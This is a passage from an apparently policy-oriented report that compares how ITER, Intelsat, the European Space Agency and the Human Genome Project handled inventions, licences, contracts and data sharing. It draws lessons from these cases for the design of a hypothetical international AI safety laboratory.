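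This gap hardly mattered in 2006, when there were few private fusion companies, but private companies do much of the research in AI. Even if the founders of a laboratory could define "AI safety" well enough to base licenses on it, they would still have to decide whether use by a company's in-house safety team counts as research use or commercial use.

### What suppliers must share of what they already had

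Suppliers keep ownership of their background intellectual property. They have to license it only if they build it into something for ITER and the project needs it, for example to build, operate or repair the reactor. The Council can also declare particular background intellectual property necessary, but only before the procurement begins.

Patented background intellectual property is licensed free of charge to the ITER Organization and for publicly sponsored fusion research in the other member states. Members can sublicense it only to research institutes and universities, a narrower right than they have for new inventions. For commercial fusion, a member that supplies a component that uses it must make its "best efforts" either to offer the component on reasonable terms or to grant a licence, and meets this obligation even if those efforts fail.

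Confidential know-how has stronger protection. The ITER Organization gets a free licence to use it to build, operate, maintain and repair the reactor, but the other members do not. If a public laboratory in India wants the same know-how for its own research, it has to pay for a licence or buy the finished part, and the supplying member again only has to make its best efforts to provide one or the other. The ITER Organization must keep the information confidential and pay compensation for any damage it causes by misusing it.

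The supplying member must also make know-how available to the ITER Organization if regulators require it for safety, quality assurance or quality control. ITER is a nuclear installation under French law. If the French authorities need to know how a company hardened a steel bolt, the supplier cannot withhold the method from the ITER Organization as a trade secret. This rule does not give the other members a right to the method.

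An AI laboratory could adapt this rule for the companies whose models it tests. A company would disclose its training methods to the laboratory for safety work but would not have to disclose them to the states that fund the laboratory. The companies would still have to trust the laboratory's staff, some of whom might be on loan from those states.

### Outsiders and members that leave

The members and the ITER Organization can license ITER inventions to companies from non-member states only under rules that the Council adopts unanimously. For its general rules on managing intellectual property, the Council seeks consensus and, if that fails, takes a weighted vote. The voting system drafted in 2006 gave Euratom three votes during construction and each of the other six members one, with six of the nine votes needed for a decision. Euratom and any three other members could therefore change how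 contractors declare their inventions. Any single member, such as Russia, could block the rules for licensing those inventions to a Canadian company.

For the members' property, this restriction applies only to generated intellectual property. The Annex does not stop a contractor from selling its older technology in Canada.

A non-member can avoid the restriction by joining, but joining also requires a unanimous vote. Canada could have been a founding member. It was one of the four participants when negotiations began in November 2001 but withdrew in December 2003, according to the European Commission.

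The Agreement entered into force in October 2007 and barred withdrawal for the first ten years. After that period, any member except Euratom, the host, became free to leave. A departing member still owes its contribution to construction costs and, if it leaves while the reactor is operating, its share of dismantling costs.

Licences survive a member's withdrawal in both directions. If the United States left, it would keep its licences to existing Japanese and Chinese inventions, and Japan and China would keep theirs to American ones. The United States would lose access to anything the other members invented after it left.

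It is less clear whether a former member can get a new commercial licence to an old invention. The Annex preserves "rights conferred" as well as licences already granted, which suggests that the former member could still ask for one. But its companies would then belong to a non-member, and the unanimous rules for outsiders might apply to them. The Council is responsible for settling any such question that the Agreement leaves open.

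### One valve, from contract to licence

Suppose Fusion for Energy, Europe's Domestic Agency, orders vacuum valves from a Spanish company. The company already has a patent on a metal seal and a secret heating process that keeps the seal from cracking. During the contract, its engineers invent a valve that closes in half the usual time.

The company has to declare the seal and the heating method before it signs. Under Fusion for Energy's *Intellectual Property Provisions*, a set of model terms, a contractor can't claim ownership of background that it failed to identify clearly. It can add an item later only if Fusion for Energy agrees, and it has to explain why it left the item out. Fusion for Energy's *Guide to filling in the background declaration* tells contractors not to list everything they know, but to include only specific items that they need for the contract or that Fusion for Energy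 needs in order to use the results.

Companies that contract directly with the ITER Organization fill in a similar form, the *Declaration of Background Intellectual Property*. For a trade secret, they must name any outsiders who have received it and state whether those people signed a confidentiality agreement.

When the engineers invent the faster valve, the company must report it to Fusion for Energy. Ownership depends on the contract: some of Fusion for Energy's model terms give it full ownership, some leave ownership with the contractor, and some divide it equally. In one actual contract, Fusion for Energy (2022) let the contractor own the results and took a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it could pass on to others.

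Suppose this contract divides ownership equally. The two owners first agree on terms for sharing the valve and then apply for a patent. The company may be tempted to keep quiet about a good idea until the contract ends, so the model terms also cover the next 24 months. If the company files a related patent application in that period without Fusion for Energy's agreement, the terms treat the application as a result of the contract unless the company can prove that it made the invention independently. The company must give 45 days' notice before publishing, and Fusion for Energy has 15 days to object.

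Several users might then want the valve:

- A state-funded institute in South Korea wants it for an experimental reactor. South Korea gets a free licence to the new valve and can pass it on to the institute. The patented seal is also free for this purpose if ITER needs it. For the secret heating method, the institute has to negotiate a price or buy finished seals.
- An American start-up wants to put the valve in a power plant that it plans to sell. The United States is entitled to a commercial licence that it can pass on to the start-up, on terms no worse than those of other licensees. Fusion for Energy can object to a nuclear licence for a company outside its members' territory, for instance on defence grounds, but it would have to square any objection with the equal treatment that the Annex requires.
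- A Japanese company wants the valve for machines that make computer chips. This use is outside fusion, so the owners can charge what they like or refuse.
- A British start-up wants it for a fusion reactor. Britain is not a member, so the owners can grant a licence only if the Council's rules for non-members allow it.

If the Spanish company later decides to sell its half of the patent, the buyer must first agree to honour the existing licences, and Fusion for Energy has three months to buy the share itself at the same price. This prevents the company from escaping its obligations by selling to a subsidiary.

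### What the members have declared and shared

ITER Organization's *ITER Members share inventions and solutions* describes a clamp that Hyun-Kook Shin of the Korean Domestic Agency invented for assembling the electrical converters that South Korea supplies. Three people used to do the job by hand, and with the clamp one person can do it faster. The clamp is now patented and listed in the ITER intellectual property database, where other members can find it and ask for a licence.

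The database held 33 records, according to the same article, which is apparently from about 2017. That is few for seven members after a decade of work, especially as the database also holds declarations of background, publications and licences (Takano 2016, *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*). Perhaps ITER's contractors mostly apply existing technology and invent little. They may also have failed to report what they did invent.

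There is some evidence of a reporting problem. *Modernizing processes and practices* (Boeva, 2018) describes a meeting of the members' intellectual property specialists, who welcomed significant advances in reporting. But Boeva, who worked in ITER's legal office, wrote that it was less clear how to ensure that people recorded, evaluated and shared intellectual property under the pressure of the construction schedule. Engineers who are behind schedule have little reason to stop and fill in a declaration.

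There are no public figures for how many licences the members have granted one another, how many were commercial or how much anyone paid. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the commercial licence, the most original part of the system, has ever mattered. There may have been little demand for commercial licences, because no company yet sells fusion power.

There is also little public record of suppliers' objections. *Enhancing collaboration on ITER intellectual property issues* (Takano, 2014) lists the topics the specialists discussed at an earlier meeting: when suppliers must disclose their background, how to protect confidential information, and what counts as an off-the-shelf item. Suppliers would be expected to resist on these points, but Takano reports no specific complaint.

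A year before that meeting, ITER's legal adviser told industry in *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* (Grammatico, 2013) that contractors to the Domestic Agencies could not label their reports proprietary once work had started. They had to declare any trade secrets and reach agreement with the ITER Organization before they won the contract.

Fusion for Energy also ran a technology transfer programme that used brokers to put its suppliers in touch with companies inside and outside fusion (Casteraz, 2022). One stated aim was to increase companies' motivation to work with Fusion for Energy. The programme fits the Annex, which leaves contractors free to make money outside fusion.

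### Private companies and the limits of membership

As the private fusion sector grew, the ITER Council asked the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies in late 2023 to engage with private companies, according to the ITER Organization's *Knowledge dissemination*. A programme that began in November 2024 gives companies based in a member country access to ITER's technical documents if they sign a user agreement. Staff first check each document for export controls and for other people's intellectual property. By April 2026 they had shared more than 10,000 documents, according to the ITER Organization's *Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project*.

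That is far more than 33, though a document and an invention are hardly comparable. The private companies seem to be mainly interested in the solutions ITER's engineers found to their problems, including the many that nobody patented. The same might be true for an AI laboratory, since much of what its staff learn about training models would be know-how.

Background property has slowed some of this sharing. The ITER Organization wanted to open-source its suite for modelling the reactor's plasma and its simulator for the reactor's control system. ITER Organization's *Fusion world* explains that it could immediately release software that it owned completely or whose background property was already public. It had to wait for the other owners to agree before releasing the rest, and it completed the release in late 2025. Anyone can now use this software, including people in countries that never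 paid for ITER.

Access to documents still depends on membership. Britain left Euratom with Brexit and decided in 2023 not to rejoin Euratom's research programme, a step that would have brought it back into ITER. When ITER held its first workshop for private fusion companies in May 2024, the news outlet Science|Business reported that wholly UK-based companies would not receive all of ITER's knowledge.

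The word "wholly" matters because a company can have offices in several countries. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which handles requests for information from the American part of the project, shares it only with US entities. But its *Accessing ITER Information* counts any company licensed to do business in the United States as US-based. A British start-up could therefore qualify by setting up an American branch. A member benefit that depends on a company's address will mostly exclude companies too small to open a second office.

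Export controls can also restrict sharing between members. The Agreement does not require any member to transfer equipment or technology in breach of its own export laws. Each government writes its own laws, so it can reduce what it has to share without leaving ITER or amending the treaty. In an AI laboratory that included both the United States and China, this exception could undo much of the promise of equal treatment, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

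Russia has stayed in ITER since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. No public figures show how often sanctions and export controls have blocked licences or document requests, for Russia or anyone else. All seven founding members still belong, so none has yet had to rely on the rule that licences survive a withdrawal.

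## How Intelsat and the European Space Agency give members access to contractors' inventions

ITER's members build most of its components themselves and ship them to France. Intelsat and the European Space Agency (ESA) instead collected money from their members and bought most of their technology from companies. A company that invents something under contract will want to keep the rights and sell the invention elsewhere, while the member states will want to use what they paid for.

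Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites and charge for its use. The United States had far more advanced satellite technology than its partners. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which suggests a similar body for advanced AI, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system. They concluded that their technology wasn't good enough and negotiated for the best terms they could get, including access to American know-how.

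### Shares in the satellites

Intelsat began with two interim agreements, which the British government published in *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (HMSO, 1966). Governments signed the first, and each government either signed the second, the Special Agreement, or chose a telecommunications body to sign it. The US signatory to the Special Agreement was the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company set up under a 1962 Act of Congress. Comsat also managed the whole system.

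Each signatory had a quota, which fixed its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. Comsat, the American signatory, had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the Vatican 0.05%. (Forethought gives Comsat's quota as 60.1%, but the quotas in the treaty add up to 100% only if it is 61%.) The founders expected to spend $200 million, so Britain would have to contribute $16.8 million and the Vatican $100,000.

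Comsat had a majority of the votes but could not make the most important decisions alone. To approve a contract worth more than $500,000, for example, it normally needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, which Britain and France together could provide.

Anyone who used the satellites paid a charge per unit of capacity. The charge covered running costs, gradual repayment of the capital and "compensation for use of capital", which worked much like interest. The signatories received the last two parts in proportion to their quotas. If these two parts came to $30 million in one year, Britain would receive 8.4% of that, or about $2.5 million. If it used only 5% of the capacity, it would have paid $1.5 million towards them, about $1 million less than it received.

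The quotas were based on a forecast of telephone traffic, and the US government expected them to differ widely from actual use by 1969. A US paper of October 1967 therefore proposed regularly adjusting each member's investment to match its use of the system. The paper is in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*, from The Papers of Clay T. Whitehead, the archive of a White House official.

The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, adopted this idea. If a country's share rose from 5% to 6%, it bought the extra 1% from members whose shares had fallen. The price depended on the assets' original cost, less depreciation and debts, rather than on their market value.

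A member whose share matched its use got back roughly what it paid in capital charges, so Intelsat became more like a cooperative than an investment fund. Intelsat's Operating Agreement, the second of the 1973 agreements, also required the board to set the return on capital close to the cost of money in world markets, with an allowance for risk, so members could expect a fair return but not a share of large profits.

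### What contractors had to share from 1964

Under the Special Agreement, contracts for satellite equipment normally had to require the contractor to disclose to Intelsat's governing committee all inventions, technical data and information that arose directly from the work. Every signatory, and any person or company in its jurisdiction, could then use them without paying royalties.

The free licence covered only equipment for Intelsat's "space segment", meaning the satellites and the facilities that tracked and controlled them. If an American contractor invented a lighter antenna while working for Intelsat, a British company could use the design free of charge to make parts for the next Intelsat satellite. The company had no right to use the design in a radar, a European television satellite or even the earth station that connected Intelsat's satellites to the British telephone network. Forethought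 lists "free access to all inventions" among the benefits of membership, which is much broader than what the treaty provided.

The clause also left out inventions and data about launchers. Among Intelsat's members, the United States had a monopoly on launchers, and Forethought notes that the same rockets could carry nuclear warheads. The founders excluded the most militarily sensitive technology as a category, so they didn't have to judge each invention separately.

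For background intellectual property, the committee only had to try to obtain rights. If the antenna included an amplifier that the contractor had patented earlier, the British company could expect rights to the amplifier only if it needed them to use the antenna, and it would have to pay for them on "fair and reasonable" terms. The rule was weaker still for work under contracts that Comsat had placed before the agreements opened for signature, where Comsat had to use its best efforts to get the other members free access. This mattered at the start because Comsat had already ordered Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, from the American company Hughes.

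The Special Agreement did not settle who would own the inventions, so that depended on each contract and on national law.

American policy discouraged members from using the technology to compete with Intelsat. The White House's *Johnson Directive* (1965, revised 1967) supported a single global system and allowed the United States to withhold space technology from other countries. A European company could therefore have a royalty-free licence to an invention and still be unable to get some of the American technology it needed to build its own satellite.

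### Wider rights from 1973

Intelsat's members negotiated the permanent agreements between 1969 and 1971. In January 1969, Comsat and the US Federal Communications Commission drafted an article on inventions. The draft, also in the Whitehead papers, would have let members use inventions outside the space segment on terms set by Intelsat's governing body, but only if that body found the use compatible with the organisation's principles and objectives. It might well have refused members that wanted to build a rival satellite system.

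The final text has no such test. Under Article 17 of the Operating Agreement, a company that wants an invention for another purpose negotiates directly with its owner. The table compares members' rights to inventions made under Intelsat contracts:

| Use by a member or a company in its territory | Interim agreements (1964) | Permanent agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat satellites and their control equipment | Free | Free |
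| Earth stations that work with Intelsat satellites | No right | Free |
| Any other purpose, such as a regional satellite or a radar | No right | Fair and reasonable terms, agreed with the owner |

As a general principle, Article 17 also requires Intelsat to acquire the rights that it and its signatories need in their common interests, "but no more than those rights". Contractors normally keep ownership of what they invent, and Intelsat's rights are non-exclusive. A company could therefore work for Intelsat without giving up other markets for its invention, and it could charge another member's company for using the invention in those markets.

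In some ways this commercial licence is better than ITER's, because it covers every industry and not only the project's own. But neither licence defines a fair and reasonable price. Intelsat's members could take Intelsat or one another to arbitration if they could not settle a dispute, while ITER's members can do so only if both sides agree. Contractors were not parties to the Intelsat treaty, however, so a member that thought a contractor's price was too high would have had to rely on the contract.

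Intelsat's board could relax the members' right to use a technology if the contractor had already, in good faith, promised a customer exclusive use of it and insisting on the right would harm Intelsat. Intelsat could also depart from the rule that the contractor keeps ownership, but only if the board found that Intelsat needed to be able to secure patent protection in any country, that the contractor could not or would not do so in time, and that keeping to the rule would harm Intelsat.

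Intelsat kept signatories informed of the general nature of available inventions only if they asked, and they then had to request the rights. All signatories were entitled to equal terms. A country with no electronics companies could ask for the same drawings as Britain, but would probably have had little use for them.

A signatory that withdrew received the value of its share over time, calculated in the same way as when shares changed hands. It normally still had to contribute to contracts that Intelsat had authorised before the signatory gave notice. It also kept any rights that would ordinarily outlast its membership. These probably included licences it had already obtained, though the withdrawal article does not mention licences.

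### How European companies got more of the work

Intelsat's early satellites came from American companies, and Europeans at first made almost nothing for them. A State Department paper of December 1968 in the Whitehead archive gives these figures:

| Satellite programme | Contract cost | Work outside the United States | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat II | $32.7 million | $0.3 million | 0.9% |
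| Intelsat III (spent by July 1968) | $32.4 million | $2.2 million | 6.5% |
| Intelsat IV (planned) | $54.8 million | $19.4 million | 35% |

British companies were to get 13.4% of the work on Intelsat IV, although Britain's quota had by then fallen to 7.3%. French companies were to get about 7%, against a quota of 5.1%. Canada was to get 2.5%, against a quota of 3.3%.

The interim agreements made no such promise. Their first rule was that Intelsat should buy the best equipment at the best price. The second was that it should distribute contracts in proportion to quotas, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and timely performance. European governments had insisted on the second rule, but France complained that experience had shown the two rules to be incompatible.

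The State Department's paper gives three reasons for the change. European companies had worked hard to become more competent, American manufacturers had formed partnerships with European and Japanese firms, and there had been "considerable bending" of the rule on quality and price. The paper estimates that European participation added $4.4 million to the cost of Intelsat IV, about 8% of the contract price.

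Australia, New Zealand, Indonesia and several Latin American countries had no plans to build satellites, and they objected to subsidising an industry in Europe. Argentina proposed that Intelsat compensate countries like itself with technical assistance and include the cost in Intelsat's contracts. India made a similar proposal at the 1969 conference. Poland, an observer, agreed that such countries were paying twice for the slow development of their industries, according to Intelsat's *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). The State Department noted that Argentina's proposal had received no support.

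The State Department's three reasons do not include access to inventions. European engineers seem to have learned mostly by making parts alongside American engineers, which gave them know-how that a patent or technical report would not. The free licence may have made such partnerships easier, because a European subcontractor did not have to buy the rights to earlier Intelsat inventions, but there are no figures for how often anyone used the licence. The State Department also had a reason to stress how much work Comsat had passed to foreigners, and the figures for Intelsat IV described planned work.

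France and Germany launched their own communications satellite, Symphonie, in 1974, on an American rocket. The first satellite of Eutelsat, a European regional system, followed in 1983. A mid-1980s report to the US Congress found that Europe and Japan had developed "commercially competitive space systems".

European governments were also funding their own satellite research in these years, so it is impossible to say how much of this progress was due to Intelsat. Intelsat also kept buying from American companies. Its satellite suppliers from the late 1960s into the 1980s included Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace (Pelton, 2025).

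### Why Intelsat's members privatised it

Intelsat had almost no competition in international satellite communications for more than a decade. It then had to compete with domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional systems such as Eutelsat in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Several of its members helped set up the regional systems.

Forethought attributes Intelsat's privatisation in 2001 mainly to a loss of support among developed countries. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices on routes between those countries. Its rules required it to charge the same prices everywhere, so it also had to cut them in developing countries, where it had few competitors and could have charged much more. The United States had supported Intelsat partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War, and that influence no longer seemed as important.

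There is no sign that the rules on inventions played a part. If anything, they simplified the sale, because the contractors owned most of the inventions, so the members had no large collection of patents to divide.

The radio frequencies and orbital positions were harder to deal with. A satellite needs a registered position above the equator and frequencies that do not interfere with its neighbours'. The member states still regard some of the positions and frequencies Intelsat used as their "Common Heritage", and a small intergovernmental body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), looks after the states' interest in them.

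ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) describes an amendment intended to protect these assets if the company gives them up, uses them in ways the treaty does not allow or goes bankrupt. The states had already lost several positions, including the one at 178° East. Four days before the amendment took effect, the national administration that had registered the position at 177° East asked to cancel it, and the states lost that position too.

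Twenty-five years after the sale, the states were still trying to secure property that they thought they had kept. The members of an AI laboratory could have the same problem with model weights or confidential test questions if they later sold the laboratory to a company. They would need to decide in the founding agreement who keeps which copies.

### Who owns inventions made for the European Space Agency

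ESA dates from 1975 and now has 23 member states. It develops scientific spacecraft, rockets and satellites for weather, navigation and communications, and it spends most of its budget on contracts with companies. Every member must contribute to its general budget and science programme in proportion to national income. Most other programmes are optional, and each state decides which to join and how much to pay.

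Article III of the ESA Convention requires the Agency to obtain suitable rights in the inventions and technical data its contractors produce. These must include rights of access, disclosure and use, and must protect the interests of ESA, the states taking part in the programme, and the people and companies in those states. If ESA owns an invention, all member states and their companies may use it free of charge for their own purposes.

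In practice ESA owns few of the inventions made under its contracts. Its standard contract conditions normally leave ownership with the contractor, as Intelsat's did after 1973, and give others different licences according to who they are and what they want to do:

- ESA can use the invention free of charge for its own programmes.
- A participating state can use it free of charge for its own public space programmes.
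- Companies and research bodies in participating states can ask for a licence. Depending on the use, and on how much of the work ESA paid for, they may get it on favourable terms or have to pay the market price.

Suppose ESA pays an Italian company to develop a radar for observing the Earth, in a programme that Italy, Spain and Norway fund. ESA can use the radar design for free on its next satellite, and the Spanish government can do the same on its own public satellite. A Norwegian company that wants to sell radar images to shipping firms would have to negotiate a price for the design. Austria, which belongs to ESA but did not join this programme, would not have the same claim to the design as Spain.

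This last rule gives states a reason to pay for optional programmes. Intelsat gave every member the same right to every invention, whereas at ESA much of the benefit goes to the states that funded the particular work. An AI laboratory could use ESA's approach if only some members wanted to pay for a project, such as tools to detect cyberattacks. It would be a poor way to spread a method that makes all AI models safer, because the states that declined to pay might be the ones whose companies most needed it.

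The Convention also requires ESA's Council to adopt rules for authorising transfers of technology and products outside the member states. A contractor that wants to license ESA-funded technology to, for example, a company in Brazil has to notify the Agency first, even if the contractor owns the patent. A board with member state representatives can then examine the proposal and advise the Director General. National export controls apply as well, so ESA's permission doesn't guarantee that the Italian government, for example, will let an Italian contractor export a radar design.

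CERN prefers companies in its member states but does not reserve its technology for them, while ITER needs a unanimous vote to approve its rules for licensing to outsiders. ESA's approach falls between the two. It can review individual transfers without giving any one state a treaty right to block the rules for everyone. Such a review would work badly for published research or open-source software, because there is no individual transfer to examine.

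### Geographical return

ESA's best-known rule concerns the contracts themselves. Under "geographical return", the companies of each member state should receive a share of ESA's contracts that roughly matches the state's share of the funding. ESA measures this with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = a state's share of the value of contracts ÷ its share of the contributions

If Belgium pays 5% of the contributions and Belgian companies receive 4.5% of the contract value, Belgium's coefficient is 4.5 ÷ 5, or 0.9. The ideal figure is 1. ESA gives more weight to contracts of technological interest, such as satellite design, so that a state cannot receive its whole share in contracts for concrete and catering. The Convention set a minimum overall coefficient of 0.8, and later Council decisions set higher targets. If a state's coefficient falls too low, ESA has to direct more work to that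 state's companies.

At least on paper, Intelsat used quotas only to choose between comparable bids. ESA has to plan how contracts will be distributed from the start, because it needs to place work in the countries that are paying. A large company bidding to build a satellite will therefore often choose some of its suppliers by nationality.

Geographical return can raise costs. A supplier may win work although a cheaper or better one exists elsewhere, two countries may each pay to develop the same skill, and building a spacecraft with companies in twelve countries takes more coordination. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed the policy for fragmenting the space industry and duplicating capacity, and recommended phasing it out.

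The total cost is difficult to measure, because nobody knows what the same satellites would have cost under open competition. The estimate for Intelsat IV, about 8% of the contract price, gives some idea of the scale. But it covers only one satellite programme, from a time when European companies were inexperienced, and it came from a government that opposed spreading contracts. ESA's costs could be higher or lower.

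The argument for the rule is that it persuades governments to contribute. A science minister who asks for €100 million for ESA can tell the finance ministry that most of the money will come back as orders for national companies. The rule also gives small countries a chance to develop an industry, which they might never do if established French, German and Italian companies won every contract.

ESA has grown from ten founding members to 23, and in November 2025 its members committed a record of about €22 billion. Geographical return probably helped, but Europe's worries about its security and its dependence on American companies must also have contributed to the 2025 figure. No state has left ESA, though that doesn't show what would happen without geographical return.

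### What a state receives for its money

Intelsat gave its members a communications service and a return on their capital. The few members with companies that could use its technical knowledge also benefited from that. ESA pays no dividends. Its members receive scientific results and public services such as weather data, though outsiders also get many of these. Members also receive contracts for their companies and licences to the technology.

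A state can benefit from an investment share even if it has no industry of its own. In the opening example, eleven of the twelve members of the AI laboratory have no large AI company. If the laboratory charged for its training method and paid the members in proportion to their investment, all twelve would earn something. Intelsat could pay a return because everyone who used its satellites had to pay for them, but a laboratory that publishes its safety methods without patents can't charge for their use. It would need another source of income, such as testing models for a fee.

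Geographical return, unlike dividends, is compatible with openness, because the laboratory could give each member a share of the work while publishing everything and charging no one. However, safety research depends on a small number of specialists and on very large computing centres, and neither is spread across countries in proportion to government contributions. The laboratory could place more routine work, such as collecting test data in national languages, in countries without an AI industry. These members might then complain, as countries without a satellite industry did at Intelsat, that they were paying for others to get the advanced work.

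## Open data and patents in genome research

Intelsat and ESA mostly left inventions with their contractors and secured licences for their members. The public laboratories that sequenced the human genome instead released their data so quickly that nobody, including themselves, had much time to claim rights in it. Celera, a private company, sequenced the same genome in competition with them and restricted what people could do with its data. Economists later compared the research on genes from the two sources, which gives unusually good evidence on whether exclusive rights slow science.

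A genome is all of an organism's DNA, which in humans is about three billion chemical letters long. Genes are the stretches that carry instructions, mostly for making proteins. Sequencing means working out the order of the letters. The Human Genome Project (HGP) sequenced the human genome between 1990 and 2003, in laboratories in several countries paid for by government agencies and a British medical charity, the Wellcome Trust. These funders could make a common rule a condition of their grants, even though the HGP had no treaty or governing council of states and so was not an intergovernmental body.

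### The Bermuda Principles

The Wellcome Trust hosted a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996 to coordinate the sequencing of the human genome. About 50 scientists and administrators came from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, according to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*. They agreed that laboratories would put raw data on the internet immediately, that nobody would see or use it before anyone else, and that they would not seek patents on it.

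A sequencing laboratory reads short fragments of DNA and uses software to join the ones that overlap. Under the Bermuda Principles, once a joined piece reached 1,000 letters, the laboratory was to post it on its website as soon as possible. Some centres would do this automatically every day. The laboratory was to send finished, annotated sequences to the public databases at once. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data policies, describes daily release as something the laboratories would attempt, although people often call it a rule of release within 24 hours.

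Publishing quickly mattered because publication would defeat any later application to patent the sequence alone. If a laboratory in Cambridge posted a stretch of DNA on Monday, a company that sequenced the same stretch on Wednesday could not patent the sequence alone.

The rule restrained the project's own members as well as outsiders. With quarterly release, a large sequencing centre would have had up to three months to search its data for promising genes and file patents on them. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, one major goal of the 1996 meeting was to stop the large centres from gaining a privileged position in the "exploitation and control" of the human sequence.

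Some patents on genes were still possible after publication. A company could download a sequence, discover what the gene did and apply for a patent on a test or drug based on that discovery. Under the Principles, the raw sequences stayed freely available, and ordinary patent law applied to later inventions.

Each country also gave up any head start for its own industry. Some groups at the meeting worried that their institutions, funders or governments would refuse. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the project, did not oppose patents in general. According to the funding notice *Fellowships, Grants, & Awards*, NIH policy accepts intellectual property in discoveries linked to useful products but promotes free circulation of research tools, especially when commercial gain is remote.

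An AI laboratory could adopt the same rule for some of its data, such as reports of how models fail. Automatically releasing everything it produces each day would be unwise, because some results may be too dangerous to publish and staff would have no time to check them.

### Celera's contracts

The geneticist Craig Venter founded Celera in 1998 and promised to sequence the genome in three years, four years ahead of the HGP. He planned to build commercial databases and release data every three months, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. When the HGP complained that this broke the Bermuda Principles, Venter pointed out that a company did not have to release anything, and added that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never".

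Celera published its draft genome in the journal *Science* in February 2001, but it kept the data on its own website instead of depositing it in GenBank, the main public database. Academic researchers could use the data without charge for non-commercial work and publish their findings. They could download up to a million letters of DNA sequence a week after accepting Celera's terms online. If they wanted more, their institution had to sign a promise not to commercialise or redistribute the data. A company that wanted to develop a product from the data needed a commercial agreement with Celera.

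Celera imposed these restrictions by contract, so it did not need a patent on any gene. The restrictions on a gene lost their effect once the HGP sequenced it, because anyone could then use the public copy and ignore Celera's terms.

Celera could download the HGP's sequence every day and combined it with its own, but the HGP could not put Celera's data into public databases. An AI laboratory that published everything would have the same problem with companies that publish nothing. However, competition from Celera led the HGP to ask for more money, speed up its work and prioritize a rough draft, so researchers probably received the public data sooner than they otherwise would have.

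### Research on the genes that Celera sequenced first

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams measured how Celera's restrictions affected later work. Her data covered about 28,000 genes. In 2001, Celera had sequenced 1,682 of them (about 6%) that the HGP had not. The HGP had sequenced all of these by 2003, so Celera's control over them lasted at most two years.

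For each gene, Williams counted papers on how variations in the gene affect people's health or other traits, and checked whether anyone offered a diagnostic test based on it. Her simplest comparison covered genes first sequenced in 2001. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of about 1.2 such papers each, compared with about 2.1 for the HGP's genes. About 3% of Celera's genes had a diagnostic test, compared with about 5% of the HGP's.

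Celera's genes may have been less interesting to begin with, because some public laboratories worked first on regions of the genome that they already knew to be medically important. To account for this, Williams added statistical controls, including for where each gene lies in the genome. She also compared each gene with itself over time, which removes the effect of any fixed differences between genes. Research on a Celera gene increased after the HGP had sequenced it and the restrictions no longer mattered.

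Williams concluded that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20–30%. The gap between Celera's genes and similar, freely available ones remained years after the restrictions ended. Scientists tend to continue with genes that they and their colleagues already study, so a gene that received little attention at first may never have caught up.

The estimate compares Celera's genes with genes that were public from the start, so it does not measure the effect on science as a whole. If researchers avoided Celera's genes and worked on public ones instead, science lost less than 20–30% of the research, and perhaps very little. The study also does not measure how much competition from Celera accelerated the public project.

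### Research on patented genes

In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams asked a similar question about patents. They collected 1,545 US patent applications that claimed human gene sequences, matched the sequences to about 15,500 genes, and tracked later scientific papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests.

A direct comparison of patented and unpatented genes would be misleading. Sampat and Williams found that patented genes had attracted more research even before anyone patented them, presumably because companies sought patents on the most promising ones. The comparison could therefore make patents look harmless, or even helpful, when they had held back research.

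They used two methods to get around this. The first compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in applications that the patent office had refused. Applicants had thought both groups of genes worth the cost of applying, and the two groups had looked similar before anyone applied.

The second method used differences between patent examiners. Suppose one examiner grants 80% of applications and a colleague in the same unit grants 60%. If the office assigns applications without regard to the genes' value, some genes receive a patent only because their application reached the more lenient examiner. Any later difference in research between the two examiners' genes is then probably due to the patents.

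Neither method showed that gene patents had, on average, an important effect on later research or products. This does not prove that the effect was zero. The comparison between examiners is less precise because it relies only on differences in decisions that came from who handled the application.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies examined different kinds of exclusivity. Celera controlled access to its sequence data, and researchers who wanted the data had to accept its contract before starting work. Patent applicants had to disclose the sequence, and by then most human sequences were already in public databases. Scientists could study a patented gene without asking anyone, and might not even know it was patented.

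Patents were also harder to enforce than Celera's terms. Celera could refuse the data to anyone who would not sign, while a patent owner has to discover that somebody is using the invention, decide that a lawsuit is worth the expense and win it. Few companies would sue a university department that had no money and might produce useful findings about the gene they had patented.

The comparison groups also differ. Williams compared restricted genes with free ones, but some genes in the refused applications may have been covered by another patent, and for years nobody could be sure what the patent office would decide. Both would make the measured effect of a patent smaller than the effect of making every gene free.

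Patents may also do serious harm in a few cases even if their average effect is about zero. *Continental drift*, a study of European testing laboratories, cites a 2001 survey in which 53% of US laboratories had decided not to develop or perform a genetic test because of a patent. A US government report in 2010 found that patents had generally limited the availability of testing. But other American studies found that patents rarely hampered research. These findings are compatible with those of Sampat and Williams, who measured whether a test existed, even if only one company offered it, and did not measure how many laboratories offered it or what patients paid.

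In 2013, the US Supreme Court ruled in a case against Myriad Genetics that isolating naturally occurring DNA does not make it patentable. Modified or synthetic DNA remains patentable. Britain and the EU still allow patents on isolated sequences, as *Intellectual property issues for open science practices in genomic-related health research* explains.

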